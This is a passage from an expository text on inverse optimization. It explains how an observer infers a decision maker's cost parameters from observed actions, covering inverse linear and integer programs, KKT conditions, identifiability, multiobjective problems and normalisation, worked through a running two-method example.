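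Errors in the other direction can go unnoticed. Many formulations replace complementary slackness with the strong duality equation, θ·x = b·λ. The two are equivalent for feasible actions, but some infeasible actions also satisfy the equation. For example, the split (2,1) is infeasible because it provides only three hours of work and five units of output. At t = 0.6, its burden is 1.6, which equals that of the best feasible split, (0,4). The equation therefore holds, and an observer who relied on it alone would accept t = 0.6 as an explanation. The observer has to check feasibility separately.

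### What a visible tie reveals

The table gives intervals for corners and single values for the middles of edges. With more methods, there are intermediate cases. Suppose there are n methods and the polyhedron of feasible actions has n dimensions. If the observed action lies in the middle of a k-dimensional face, the normals of the binding constraints generate a cone of dimension n − k. With three methods, a corner gives a solid cone, the middle of an edge gives a flat wedge, and the middle of a two-dimensional face gives a single ray, which normalisation reduces to a point. The set of parameters that explain an action is smaller when the agent could move in more directions without losing utility.

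The observer cannot detect a tie from a single corner choice. If an agent with t = 1/2 chooses (3,1), the consistent set still runs from 1/4 to 1/2, as it would for an agent with t = 0.3. A mixture such as (1.5, 2.5) reveals the tie, and so can two different corner choices in the same context. If the agent picks (3,1) one day and (0,4) another, the first choice implies t ≤ 1/2 and the second implies t ≥ 1/2, so t = 1/2.

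This precision is somewhat suspect. If t comes from a distribution with a density, it equals 1/2 with probability zero, so an action in the middle of an edge may well have a cause other than t = 1/2. Suppose method 2 was available for only 2.5 hours and the observer did not know this. An agent with t = 0.7 would then choose (1.5, 2.5), and the observer would conclude that t is exactly 1/2. An observer who knew about the limit would add the limit's normal, (0, −1), to the list and find that t could be anything from 1/2 to 1.

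A corner can also leave a single value if the restrictions on θ exclude the rest of its cone. At (8,0) the binding normals are (0,1) and (−1,0), which generate a wide cone, but burdens can't be negative, so only t = 0 remains. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* states more generally that when the weights must be nonnegative and sum to one, a corner leaves more than one parameter only if the nonnegative part of its cone has at least two dimensions.

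### The inverse linear program

The binding constraints give an explicit form to Ahuja and Orlin's inverse problem, which looks for the consistent parameter nearest to a guess c. With the total absolute change as the measure of distance, it is to

minimise Σ |θⱼ − cⱼ| subject to θ = Σ λᵢaᵢ and λᵢ ≥ 0,

where the second sum again runs over the binding constraints. The unknowns are θ and λ. Complementary slackness multiplies λᵢ by the slack in constraint i, which would be a product of two unknowns if the action were unknown too. But the observer has seen the action and can calculate each slack, so the condition only removes the non-binding constraints from the sum. What remains is linear.

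Ahuja and Orlin use a standard substitution to remove the nonlinear absolute values. They write θⱼ − cⱼ as αⱼ − βⱼ, with both parts nonnegative, and minimise the sum of αⱼ + βⱼ over all j. At the minimum, at least one part of each pair is zero, because otherwise reducing both equally would lower the sum without changing their difference. So αⱼ + βⱼ equals the absolute change. To minimise the largest change instead of the total, they add one variable that must be at least as large as every αⱼ + βⱼ, and minimise that. Both problems are linear programs that ordinary software can solve.

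Suppose the observer guesses burdens of (0.7, 0.3) and then sees (3,1). Consistency requires θ₁ ≤ θ₂, so the guess must change by at least 0.4 in total. The observer can lower the first burden to reach (0.3, 0.3), raise the second to reach (0.7, 0.7), or do some of each to reach (0.5, 0.5). All three correspond to t = 1/2 after normalisation.

Ahuja and Orlin also show that the dual of this inverse problem is nearly the agent's own problem. It keeps the guessed costs and the binding constraints, drops the other constraints, and lets each part of the action move at most one unit from its observed value. In the example, the best such move is from (3,1) to (2,2), which lowers the guessed burden from 2.4 to 2. The saving of 0.4 equals the smallest total change to the guess. This change therefore measures how much the agent would seem to be wasting, within one unit of the observed action, if the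 guess were right.

The distance depends on the scale of the guess. Bulut and Ralphs point out that proportional parameters describe the same preferences but generally lie at different distances from c. A guess of (7, 3) would need a correction of 4 instead of 0.4. They also note that when the action lies inside a full-dimensional feasible set, the nearest consistent parameter is zero. After seeing (4, 4), a solver would therefore return (0, 0) without any warning. Requiring the burdens to sum to one makes the problem infeasible in this case, which at least alerts the observer. This requirement is linear as long as burdens can't be negative. If some can be, the usual approach is to fix the sum of their absolute values instead, but the problem is then no longer a single linear program.

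### Costs that are not linear

For a smooth convex cost, the gradient of the cost at the observed action replaces θ in the rule. The gradient lists how fast the cost rises with each part of the action. If the constraints are Ax ≥ b, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions state that x is optimal if and only if

∇f(x, θ) = Σ λᵢaᵢ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the binding constraints as before. For convex constraints that are curved, the normals depend on x, and the equivalence requires a further condition, for instance that some action satisfies every constraint with room to spare. Chan and colleagues credit Iyengar and Kang (2005) with using the KKT conditions to turn inverse problems of this kind into tractable ones. If the gradient is linear in θ, so are the conditions, since the observer knows x.

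In the version of the two-method example where each further hour is more tiring than the last, the burden is t·x₁² + (1 − t)·x₂². Its gradient at (3,1) is (6t, 2 − 2t), which must lie in the same wedge as before, where the second component is between one and three times the first. So 6t ≤ 2 − 2t ≤ 18t, which puts t between 1/10 and 1/4. With linear burdens, the same observation put t between 1/4 and 1/2. The two intervals share only an endpoint, so an observer who is unsure which form is right can say much less about t than either interval suggests.

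A curved cost also changes what an action in the middle of an edge means. Along the edge from (3,1) to (0,4), the best split is (4 − 4t, 4t), so an agent who chooses (1.5, 2.5) reveals that t = 5/8 without being indifferent between the points on the edge. Such observations are no longer rare coincidences. An action at which no constraint binds can also be informative if the cost has a minimum inside the feasible set, where the gradient must be zero. For example, a person may set an air conditioner to the temperature they like best.

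### Actions that come in whole units

Many actions are discrete, such as whether a driver takes a road or a firm opens a warehouse. With linear costs, the consistent set is still a cone defined by the inequalities θ·(z − x) ≥ 0, but the observer can no longer rely on the binding constraints to describe it.

Suppose that the agent in the two-method example can work only whole hours, and that the job needs 3.5 hours of work and 5.5 units of output instead of 4 and 6. Whole hours yield whole numbers of both, so the agent has the same options under either pair of requirements, and (3,1) is still optimal for t between 1/4 and 1/2. But (3,1) now exceeds each requirement by half a unit, so neither binds, and the rule for linear programs returns only the zero parameter. *Inverse Optimization with Discrete Decisions* (Chua and Zhu, 2025) gives a similar example, in which the true cone is wide and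 the rule finds none of it. The rule never accepts a wrong parameter here, because an action that is best among all splits is also best among whole-hour splits, but it can miss nearly all the right ones.

In this example, rounding the requirements up to 4 and 6 solves the problem. Finding the right tighter constraints is much harder in larger problems. An exact theory of duality for discrete problems replaces the list of prices λ with a function, but Chan and colleagues report that the resulting inverse problem is exponentially large.

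The usual approach generates the inequalities only as they are needed. *Cutting plane algorithms for the inverse mixed integer linear programming problem* (Wang, 2009) introduced an algorithm that alternates between two problems. The master problem finds the parameter closest to the guess that satisfies the inequalities collected so far. The subproblem solves the agent's forward problem for that parameter. If some feasible action has a lower objective value than the observed one, that action gives a new inequality, or cut, and the master problem runs again. Otherwise, the candidate parameter is consistent and the algorithm stops. The algorithm needs only the corners of the convex hull of the feasible actions, so it stops after finitely many rounds, though the number of corners can be exponential.

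Suppose the observer guesses t = 0.7, requires the per-unit burdens to sum to one, and sees (3,1). At t = 0.7 the best split is (0,4), with a total burden of 1.2 against 2.4 for (3,1). This gives the cut t ≤ 1/2, and the closest remaining value to the guess is 1/2. At t = 1/2, (3,1) has a burden of 2 and no split has a lower one, so the algorithm stops after one cut. It never finds the other bound, t ≥ 1/4, which isn't needed to correct this guess. At t = 1/2, (3,1) and (0,4) tie. Ties are common when the guess lies outside the consistent set, because the nearest point of the set is on its boundary. The solver may therefore return (0,4), so the stopping test has to compare burdens instead of checking whether the two actions match.

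Each round requires solving a discrete problem, which may be slow. Bodur, Chan and Zhu (2020), in *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization*, observe that an alternative's cut depends on its direction from the observed action, not its distance. Seen from (3,1), the splits (2,2) and (0,4) lie in the same direction, so both give t ≤ 1/2. The nearby split (2,2), together with (6,0), is enough to describe the whole consistent set. Bodur and colleagues therefore search for better actions in a small region around the observed one, called a trust region, and enlarge it when it yields no more cuts. They also remove the region at intervals, because a better action may be far away and the algorithm can't confirm a parameter without checking the full problem. Their methods solved larger and harder instances than Wang's. However, Elhedhli and Okur (2025), in *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization*, report that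 83 of the test instances, which came from 73 benchmark problems, remained unsolved by every version within an hour.

Stopping early is of little use, because each candidate before the last is inconsistent with the observed action. To avoid this problem, Chua and Zhu start from the relaxed problem, which allows fractions, and add a constraint that cuts off the observed action. They then collect the parameters for which the observed action is at least as good as every point that remains. If the constraint removes no other corner of the hull, all these parameters are consistent. A deeper cut finds more parameters, but some may be inconsistent with the observed action.

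They tested this on a problem of choosing among 50 projects under five budget limits. For each project, they asked how far its revenue could change, with the other revenues fixed, before the chosen set stopped being optimal. The ordinary relaxation recovered none of the true ranges. The deepest safe cut recovered 14.9 per cent, and a cut three times as deep recovered 38.5 per cent but overshot the true ranges by 3.9 per cent.

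Elhedhli and Okur give up exactness and instead look for a parameter near the guess that gives the observed action an objective value only slightly above the relaxed problem's optimum. In 95 per cent of 177 instances, at least one of their two models brought the action within 1 per cent of optimal, and average running times were under half a second. The parameters they find may lie just outside the consistent set, but cutting planes can then find one inside it.

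Some of this difficulty is inherent. Bulut and Ralphs prove that deciding whether any consistent parameter lies within a given distance of the guess is coNP-complete. A short list of better alternatives can prove that the answer is no, but proving a yes requires ruling out every alternative. By contrast, in the agent's own problem, deciding whether any action has an objective value at or below a given threshold is NP-complete, and one such action is enough to prove a yes.

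### Combining observations from different contexts

With observations from several contexts and a fixed parameter, the observer takes the intersection of the individual consistent sets:

C(u₁, x₁) ∩ C(u₂, x₂) ∩ … ∩ C(u_N, x_N).

Another observation can shrink this intersection but never enlarge it. When the cost is linear in θ, each set is a convex cone, and so is the intersection. The observer can put all the inequalities into one inverse problem, with separate weights λ for each observation and the same θ throughout.

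A simpler job shows how a second context helps. In the one-requirement task, the agent chooses hours x₁ and x₂, neither of them negative, subject to

x₁ + a·x₂ ≥ a.

One hour of method 2 achieves as much as a hours of method 1, where the context a is a positive number that the observer knows. The hourly burdens are still t and 1 − t. The agent can do the job with a hours of method 1, at a burden of a·t, or with one hour of method 2, at a burden of 1 − t. Choosing (a, 0) reveals that a·t ≤ 1 − t, or t ≤ 1/(1 + a), while choosing (0, 1) reveals that t ≥ 1/(1 + a). An agent who mixes the two methods without wasting any time reveals that t = 1/(1 + a).

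Suppose the agent has already chosen (3, 1) in the original job, so t lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and now faces the one-requirement task with a = 2. If the agent chooses (2, 0), then t ≤ 1/3, and the consistent set shrinks to the interval from 1/4 to 1/3. If the agent chooses (0, 1), the set shrinks to the interval from 1/3 to 1/2.

The second context helps only because its threshold, 1/3, lies inside the first interval. With a = 4 the threshold would be 1/5, and every agent with t between 1/4 and 1/2 would choose (0, 1), so the observer would learn nothing new about t. The observer could still detect a faulty assumption. If the agent chose (4, 0), t would have to be at most 1/5, and the intersection would be empty, so no fixed t could explain both choices. The observer can narrow the first interval only by using a value of a between 1 and 3. Whether further tasks can shrink it to a point depends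 on which contexts are available.

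## When actions identify the parameter and when they do not

A parameter is identified if no other allowed parameter would produce the same distribution of observations. Each observation is a context together with the action the agent took in it, perhaps recorded with error. If h(θ) stands for the distribution that θ produces, then θ is identified when

h(θ′) = h(θ) implies θ′ = θ.

The definition compares whole distributions, as if the observer had unlimited data. More data may help an observer who has seen little, but no amount of data of that kind can separate two parameters that produce the same distribution. A parameter is partially identified when unlimited data narrow it to a set but not to a point. In the two-method example, agents with t = 0.3 and t = 0.4 both choose (3,1) every time, so an observer who watches either agent forever learns only that t lies between 1/4 and 1/2.

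### What no choice can reveal

Some features of a cost function never affect choices. One is the scale of a linear cost, which is why the observer needs a normalisation. More generally, any strictly increasing transformation of the total cost leaves every choice unchanged. A cost that is the same for every option also has no effect. If every split of the job requires the same drive to work, the observer can't tell from the split how much the agent minds driving.

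Constants can also hide inside the parameter. Suppose the job takes exactly four hours in total, instead of at least four. Then x₂ = 4 − x₁, and the total burden is

θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ = 4θ₂ + (θ₁ − θ₂)x₁.

The term 4θ₂ is the same for every split, so the agent's choice depends only on the sign of θ₁ − θ₂. The agent chooses (3,1) if method 1 is less burdensome and (0,4) if method 2 is. As long as the total is fixed in each job, even if it differs between jobs, the observer learns only whether t is above or below 1/2.

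The same difficulty occurs in finance. *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data* (2025) aims to recover both an investor's aversion to risk, θ, and a vector c of costs that the investor attaches to the assets. For a portfolio x that holds some of every asset, the optimality condition is

θΣx + c = μ − λ1,

where μ lists the expected returns, Σ is their covariance matrix, 1 is a vector of ones, and the number λ adjusts so that the portfolio uses exactly the available budget. Adding the same amount to every asset's cost only changes λ, so the overall level of c is unidentifiable. A single portfolio doesn't identify θ either, because for any θ one can solve the equation for a c that fits. The paper's conditions for a unique answer are a normalisation and enough variation in μ and Σ.

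A component of θ may never affect the choice. If all the jobs take place by day, any penalty for night work fits the data. An option that the agent could take but always avoids is a little more informative. If a driver never uses an available toll road, the observer can infer a lower bound on how much the driver minds the toll, but no upper bound.

### A constraint can hide the parameter

Aswani and colleagues illustrate identification with three small problems in which the action x is a single number and θ lies between 0 and 2.

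| Forward problem | Best action | What the action reveals |
|---|---|---|
| minimise (x − θ)² | θ | θ exactly |
| minimise (x − θ)² with x ≤ 1 | the smaller of θ and 1 | θ exactly if x is below 1; if x = 1, only that θ is between 1 and 2 |
| minimise (x − θ − u)² with x ≤ 1 | the smaller of θ + u and 1 | θ exactly if x is below 1 |

In the problem with the limit but no u, whether θ is identified depends on its true value. An agent with θ = 0.6 chooses 0.6 and reveals θ, while agents with θ = 1.2 and θ = 1.9 both choose 1.

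Adding the context u can restore identification. When u = −1, the best action is θ − 1, which never exceeds the limit of 1, so the action always identifies θ. Aswani and colleagues therefore give u ≤ −1 with positive probability as a sufficient condition. This condition works for every θ in the range, but a weaker one may be enough for a particular θ. If θ = 1.5, a context of u = −0.6 is enough, because the agent chooses 0.9, which is below the limit. If u is always −0.5, however, an agent who chooses 1 could have any θ between 1.5 and 2.

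The costs in these problems are strictly convex, so there is exactly one best action for every θ and u, and an observer who knew θ could predict the action perfectly. Identification still fails because the limit stops the action from changing with θ. Something similar happens at a corner in the linear case, where the best split stays at (3,1) as t rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

### Repeating a choice and varying the context

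*Pooled Inverse Optimization* points out that repeating a corner choice in one context doesn't shrink the set of θ consistent with that choice. If the records are noisy, repetition helps the observer work out which corner the agent chose, but not where θ lies within that corner's cone.

When costs are linear, a unique optimum stays optimal after any small enough change in θ (Mangasarian's theorem). A parameter therefore can't be identified from a single context unless it produces a tie between optimal actions. Almost no parameter produces a tie, so almost none can be identified from one context, however often the observer sees the choice.

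Some applications have only one context by design. *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation* (Babier, Chan and colleagues, 2018) fits one cost vector to many decisions about the same linear problem. In the paper's application, the decisions are radiation doses that several machine-learning models predict for one patient, and the aim is a treatment plan that balances them.

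Varying the context helps because a different context can make the agent's choice depend on θ in a different way. In the air-conditioning example of Aswani and colleagues, a person chooses a setting x between 70 and 76 degrees Fahrenheit to minimise

θ₁(x − 76)² + (x − θ₂ − u)²,

where u is the outside temperature and the θ₁ term represents the wish to save energy. Between the limits, the best setting is

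x = (76θ₁ + θ₂ + u)/(1 + θ₁).

Suppose the person chooses 74 when it is 88 degrees outside. This gives one equation, θ₂ = −14 − 2θ₁, for two unknowns, and more days at 88 degrees only repeat it. If the person also chooses 75 when it is 92 degrees, the setting rises one degree when the outside temperature rises four. So 1 + θ₁ = 4, which gives θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = −20. A day at 100 degrees would be less useful. The best setting without the limits would be 77, so the person would choose the upper limit, 76, and the observer would get an inequality instead of an equation.

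An observer may not need to identify the parameter. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) notes that all the parameters compatible with the observed actions can give the same answer to the observer's question. For example, an observer who knows only that t lies between 1/4 and 1/2 can predict with certainty that the agent will use method 2 in the one-requirement task with a = 4.

### From many contexts to a single parameter

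In the one-requirement task, where an hour of method 2 is worth *a* hours of method 1, the agent uses method 1 when *a* is below (1 − *t*)/*t* and method 2 when *a* is above it. If *t* lies strictly between 0 and 1 and *a* has a positive density at every positive value, then *t* is identified.

To prove this, take any two candidates s < t. When a is between (1 − t)/t and (1 − s)/s, an agent with parameter s uses method 1 and an agent with parameter t uses method 2. Such values of a have positive probability, so s and t produce different distributions of choices. For s = 0.30 and t = 0.35, these values of a lie between about 1.86 and 2.33.

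This argument concerns unlimited data. After finitely many choices between the two methods, the observer still has an interval, and we want to show that it shrinks to the true value as the number of choices grows. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* proves a general lemma of this kind. Let θ* be the true parameter and x*(u, θ) the action that an agent with parameter θ takes in context u. After N contexts, the parameters consistent with the observations are those that give the same N actions as θ*.

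The lemma assumes that the contexts are independent draws from one distribution and that the set of allowed parameters is closed and bounded. It also requires every wrong parameter θ to have a neighbourhood O and a positive-probability set of contexts B such that every parameter in O leads to a different action from θ* in every context in B. Then, with probability one, the set of surviving parameters shrinks to θ* as N grows.

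The proof works by eliminating whole neighbourhoods at a time:

1. Draw a small open region V around θ*. The allowed parameters outside V form a closed and bounded set.
2. The neighbourhoods O of these parameters cover that set. Because the set is closed and bounded, finitely many of them, O₁ to Oₘ, are enough to cover it.
3. Each Oⱼ has a set of contexts Bⱼ that occurs with some probability pⱼ > 0. Sooner or later a context from Bⱼ turns up, and the agent's action in it rules out all of Oⱼ.
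4. Once this has happened for all m neighbourhoods, every surviving parameter is in V. Since V can be as small as we like, the survivors close in on θ*.

The chance that some neighbourhood has not been ruled out after N draws is at most (1 − p₁)^N + … + (1 − pₘ)^N, which falls exponentially in N. But a smaller V may require more neighbourhoods with rarer contexts, so a precise answer can need many more draws than a rough one.

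In the one-requirement task, suppose t is between 0.05 and 0.95 and its true value is 0.4. For the wrong value 0.45, we can take O to be the values of t between 0.44 and 0.46, and B to be the values of a between about 1.27 and 1.5. When a is in B, an agent with t = 0.4 uses method 1, while an agent with any t in O uses method 2.

The neighbourhoods are needed because there are infinitely many wrong parameters. If each context eliminated them only one at a time, some far from θ* might always remain. The lemma also assumes that the actions are observed exactly. If the records are noisy, different actions must produce different distributions of records, as they do with Gaussian errors.

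### When the contexts come in whole numbers

Now suppose a is always a whole number and every whole number has positive probability. The boundary values are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. An agent with t = 0.4 uses method 1 when a = 1 and method 2 whenever a is 2 or more. Every other agent with t strictly between 1/3 and 1/2 does the same, so even unlimited data can't narrow t further than this interval.

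A data set that is good enough for one agent can be nearly useless for another, because some gaps are much wider than others. Agents with t above 1/2 use method 2 in every context, so the observer can't distinguish t = 0.6 from t = 0.9. By contrast, t = 0.07 lies in the gap between 1/15 and 1/14, which is less than 0.005 wide.

If t is exactly 1/3, the methods tie when a = 2, since two hours of method 1 and one hour of method 2 both have a burden of 2/3. What the observer learns then depends on how the agent breaks the tie:

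- If the agent always uses method 1 at a = 2, the choices are the same as for an agent with t between 1/4 and 1/3.
- If the agent always uses method 2 at a = 2, they are the same as for an agent with t between 1/3 and 1/2.
- If the agent sometimes uses one method and sometimes the other at a = 2, only t = 1/3 can explain the choices, so the observer learns t exactly.

The definition of identification needs a tie-breaking rule, because θ alone doesn't determine the distribution of actions at a tie. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* assumes some rule that does not depend on the true parameter. The rule also affects the endpoints of the gaps. After seeing method 2 at a = 3, an observer can exclude t = 1/4 if they know that the agent uses method 1 in every tie, but not otherwise.

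### A condition in three parts

Aswani and colleagues state a condition under which the true parameter θ₀ is identified from noisy records:

1. The recorded action is y = x + w, where x belongs to S(u, θ₀). The error w has mean zero and finite variance, and is independent of u and x.
2. For every other allowed θ, there is a set of contexts with positive probability in which S(u, θ) and S(u, θ₀) are a positive distance apart.
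3. For every allowed θ, the contexts in which S(u, θ) has more than one member have probability zero.

The assumption that errors have mean zero suits mistakes in recording the agent's actions better than mistakes by the agent. Suppose the agent aims for (3,1) and sometimes slips, but always finishes the job. Because (3,1) is a corner of the feasible set, it can't be the average of other feasible splits, so the agent's errors can't have mean zero. Errors from a clock that sometimes gains and sometimes loses time could have mean zero, because the clock may record splits that would not have finished the job.

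The requirement that the argmin sets be apart fails when a is a whole number, because t = 0.4 and t = 0.45 then have the same argmin set in every context. The requirement is also cautious. In the original two-method job, suppose the true value is t = 0.3, so the agent chooses (3,1). At t = 1/4, the whole edge from (6,0) to (3,1) is optimal, so an agent with that value might also have chosen (3,1). The distance is therefore zero, and the job doesn't count as separating the two values.

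The earlier results about ties fixed the context and drew θ at random. The condition that ties have probability zero instead fixes θ and draws the context at random, and it must hold for every allowed θ, including values far from the truth. The original job fails this condition even if the true value of t is 0.3, because it has only one context, in which an agent with t = 1/2 would certainly face a tie. The one-requirement task meets the condition if a varies continuously, because each t strictly between 0 and 1 produces a tie at only one value of a. (At t = 0 or t = 1, there would be ties in every context because the agent wouldn't mind wasting hours of one method.) If a is a whole number, the task fails because a = 2 has positive probability and produces a tie at t = 1/3.

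Aswani and colleagues call this part of the condition mild. It holds when the forward problem is strictly convex, or when it is a linear program whose random coefficients come from a continuous distribution. For example, suppose each method also has a visible price, the cost is (θ + u)·x, and the prices u have a density. Then θ + u also has a density for every fixed θ, so the earlier proof that ties have probability zero applies. But it's easy to find problems where this part fails. If the prices instead multiply the hidden burdens, a zero burden stays zero at any price, and any ties it causes remain. Two identical workstations with the same price also tie in every context.

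The demand matters because Aswani and colleagues measure fit by the distance from the record to the nearest optimal action, so a parameter with many optimal actions can fit well just because a record is more likely to be near one of them. Suppose again that t is 0.3 and the agent always chooses (3,1), but the records scatter around that point. Only (3,1) is optimal at the true value, while the whole edge from (3,1) to (0,4) is optimal at t = 1/2. The nearest point on that edge is never further from a record than (3,1) is, and is often closer, so the wrong value fits better on average. More data of the same kind won't change this.

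The condition is sufficient for identifying t but not necessary. In the original job, an agent with t = 1/2 who chooses (3,1) on some days and (0,4) on others violates the condition, but an observer who sees these choices without error can still identify t.

### Costs with several known terms

Suppose the cost is again a weighted sum θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θₚφₚ(x) of known basis functions with unknown weights. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* gives a test of whether the observed actions determine the weights up to scale. It applies when exactly one constraint binds at each observed action and has a positive multiplier.

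Under these conditions, the gradient of the total cost must point along the normal of the binding constraint, so its component along the constraint's boundary is zero. The gradient is linear in θ, so each action gives linear equations for the weights. The true weights solve all the equations, and so does any multiple of them. The data determine the weights up to scale if and only if there are no other solutions. With p weights, this means the equations must have rank p − 1. To compute the rank, let Φₖ be the matrix whose columns are the gradients of the basis functions at the k-th action, and let Pₖ be the matrix that removes the component along the normal. Then the matrix

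Φ₁ᵀP₁Φ₁ + Φ₂ᵀP₂Φ₂ + …

must have rank p − 1.

As an example, take the version of the two-method job with burden θ₁x₁² + θ₂x₂², and add a term θ₃x₁x₂ for the trouble of switching between methods. The agent chooses (1.5, 2.5), where only the work requirement x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4 binds. Its normal is (1,1), so the two components of the gradient must be equal:

3θ₁ + 2.5θ₃ = 5θ₂ + 1.5θ₃, or 3θ₁ − 5θ₂ + θ₃ = 0.

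The rank is 1, but the test requires 2. Both (0.625, 0.375, 0) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) solve the equation, so the observer can't tell whether the agent minds switching.

Not every new context helps. If the job needs eight hours instead of four, the agent chooses (3,5), and the resulting equation is just the old one doubled. A different trade-off between the methods is more informative. Suppose that in another job an hour of method 1 achieves twice as much as an hour of method 2, and the requirement is 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 10. If the agent chooses (4.5, 1), we get

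9θ₁ − 4θ₂ − 8θ₃ = 0.

The rank is now 2, and the only weights that solve both equations and sum to one are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

An action with n components gives at most n − 1 independent equations in this setting, so a single action can't determine the weights if there are more weights than components. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) finds a similar rank deficiency for controllers when there are too few observations. The test doesn't apply at corners, where several constraints bind at once and the observer gets inequalities rather than equations.

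### Agents with several objectives

Sometimes the observer sees the decisions of many people who share the same objectives but weigh them differently. In *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, Dong and Zeng (2018) study what can be learned about the parameter θ of these objectives when the weights are unknown. An action is efficient if no feasible action does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Dong and Zeng call the problem identifiable at θ if the set of efficient actions for θ is not contained in the efficient set for any other allowed parameter.

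The definition uses containment because a parameter whose efficient set contains the true one's can explain every decision that the true parameter can. A smaller efficient set is less of a problem because people with a wide enough range of weights will eventually choose a decision outside it.

Suppose many agents face the two-method job and each wants to minimise both the hours on method 1 and the hours on method 2. The efficient set consists of the edge from (6,0) to (3,1) and the edge from (3,1) to (0,4). If their two objectives are instead 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂, weighted averages of these correspond to values of t from 0.1 to 0.9. That range includes both boundary values, 1/4 and 1/2, so the efficient set is the same and the observer can't tell which pair of objectives the agents have.

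Dong and Zeng construct a similar pair of problems with curved objectives. One has objectives f₁ and f₂, and the other has 5f₁ + f₂ and 6f₂. An agent with the second pair of objectives can never put more than five-sixths of the total weight on f₁. But agents who put more weight than that on f₁ would all choose (0,0), because the constraints stop them from going lower, and (0,0) is already in both efficient sets. The two sets are therefore the same, though they would differ without the constraints, as in the problem with the limit x ≤ 1.

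Identification also fails in simpler ways, since rescaling the objectives or listing them in a different order doesn't change the efficient set. A normalisation, or prior knowledge of some coefficients, resolves these cases. To check for other failures, Dong and Zeng propose a numerical test. From an estimate of θ, it generates a sample of efficient actions, then searches for the parameter farthest from the estimate that keeps them all efficient. If that parameter differs from the estimate, the problem is probably not identifiable.

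They suggest collecting more data, finding out how some decision makers weigh the objectives, or fixing some coefficients. More data can help if the sample has missed part of the efficient set. But if two parameters have the same efficient set and nothing is known about the weights, more decisions from the same problem can't distinguish them.

An observer can sometimes find the efficient set without identifying the objectives. Dong and Zeng simulated 20 noisy decisions by people who wanted to maximise each of three quantities. One of the estimated objectives gave equal weight to two of the quantities and ignored the third, so it matched none of the true objectives. The estimated objectives still had the same efficient set as the true ones.

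## What counts as explaining an action: indifference, normalisation and tie-breaking

So far, a parameter has counted as an explanation of an action whenever the action belonged to its argmin set. But the argmin set may contain other actions too, so there are two standards to keep apart. A parameter θ weakly explains x if no feasible action costs less than x, and strictly explains x if every other feasible action costs more:

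weak: x is in S(u, θ)

strict: S(u, θ) = {x}.

In the two-method example, t = 0.3 strictly explains the split (3,1). The value t = 1/2 explains it only weakly, and explains (0,4) and (2,2) equally well.

When the cost and constraints are linear, Mangasarian's theorem implies that θ strictly explains an action if and only if it lies in the interior of the action's cone of consistent parameters. For (3,1), this condition excludes only the endpoints, t = 1/4 and t = 1/2. The cone of an action in the middle of an edge has no interior, so no θ strictly explains (1.5, 2.5).

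### The parameter that explains everything

If the difference came down to a few endpoints, it would hardly matter. But weak explanation has a more serious problem:

1. A parameter explains an action if no feasible action has a lower cost.
2. If the cost is a weighted sum of known terms, with weights θ, then every action costs zero when θ = 0.
3. So θ = 0 explains every feasible action in every context.
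4. A parameter that explains every possible record gives no reason to expect one action rather than another.

A parameter can therefore fit all the data and still be useless for prediction. Setting the burdens to zero would explain even the agent who chose (6,0) on Monday and (0,4) on Tuesday for the same job.

The problem also arises in practice. Chan and colleagues warn that classical inverse models may return a zero cost vector when the data are imperfect, as with (4,4). A zero reward causes the same problem when an observer infers rewards from behaviour over time.

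An agent may really be indifferent, in which case θ = 0 is true and an observer who excludes it will infer preferences that don't exist. For example, if an indifferent agent happens to choose (3,1), the observer will conclude that t is between 1/4 and 1/2. More choices would probably expose the mistake, since the agent would eventually choose something like (4,4). So θ = 0 is a reasonable hypothesis, but fitting the data is no evidence for it, because it would fit any data.

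Most of the literature assumes that the agent cares about something, and either excludes zero from the allowed parameters or uses a stricter standard for an explanation than the one in step 1.

### Excluding zero by normalisation

The normalisation in the two-method example excludes zero by requiring the burdens to be nonnegative and to sum to one. The set of such weights is called the simplex. It is convex, which means that the average of any two allowed parameters is also allowed, and linear constraints define it, so ordinary solvers can handle it. But the observer must already know the sign of every weight, such as whether a driver dislikes motorways or enjoys them.

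The unit sphere, which contains all parameters of length one, allows any combination of signs but isn't convex. The average of (1,0) and (0,1) has length 0.71, and the average of (1,0) and (−1,0) is zero, which the rule was meant to exclude. Allowing every length up to one would restore convexity, but it would also allow zero.

A compromise is to require the largest absolute weight to be exactly 1. The allowed parameters then form the surface of a cube, whose faces are flat, so the observer can fix one weight at 1 or −1, solve the problem on that face, and repeat this for the other faces. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) does this for one of the methods it tests, solving 20 linear programs for ten weights. Fixing the sum of the absolute values instead would give a surface with 1,024 faces.

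The observer can also fix one coefficient at 1. This constraint is linear, and it makes the other weights easy to interpret. If a litre of fuel has weight 1, every other weight is measured in litres of fuel. But the constraint assumes that the agent cares about using fuel. If the driver's employer pays for it, the true weight may be zero, and then no allowed parameter is correct.

Sometimes the observer can normalise the multipliers λ of the binding constraints instead of θ. *Inverse Learning* (2020) points out that the linear rule Σλᵢ = 1 is enough if none of the relevant constraints is redundant or an equality. An equality causes trouble because it amounts to two opposite inequalities. If the agent must spend exactly three hours on method 1, the constraints with normals (1,0) and (−1,0) both bind, and giving each a weight of 1/2 produces θ = 0 again.

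These rules can lead to different conclusions from the same action. In an example from *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, the agent chooses (0,0) from the feasible set defined by x₁ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. Both constraints bind, so the consistent parameters form the cone between the directions (1,0) and (1,−1). The table includes two rules besides the sphere and the simplex.

| Normalisation | Consistent parameters |
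|---|---|
| length one | all unit vectors from (1,0) to (0.71, −0.71) |
| nonnegative, sum of one | (1,0) only |
| θ₁ = 1 | (1, θ₂) with θ₂ from −1 to 0 |
| θ₂ = 1 | none |

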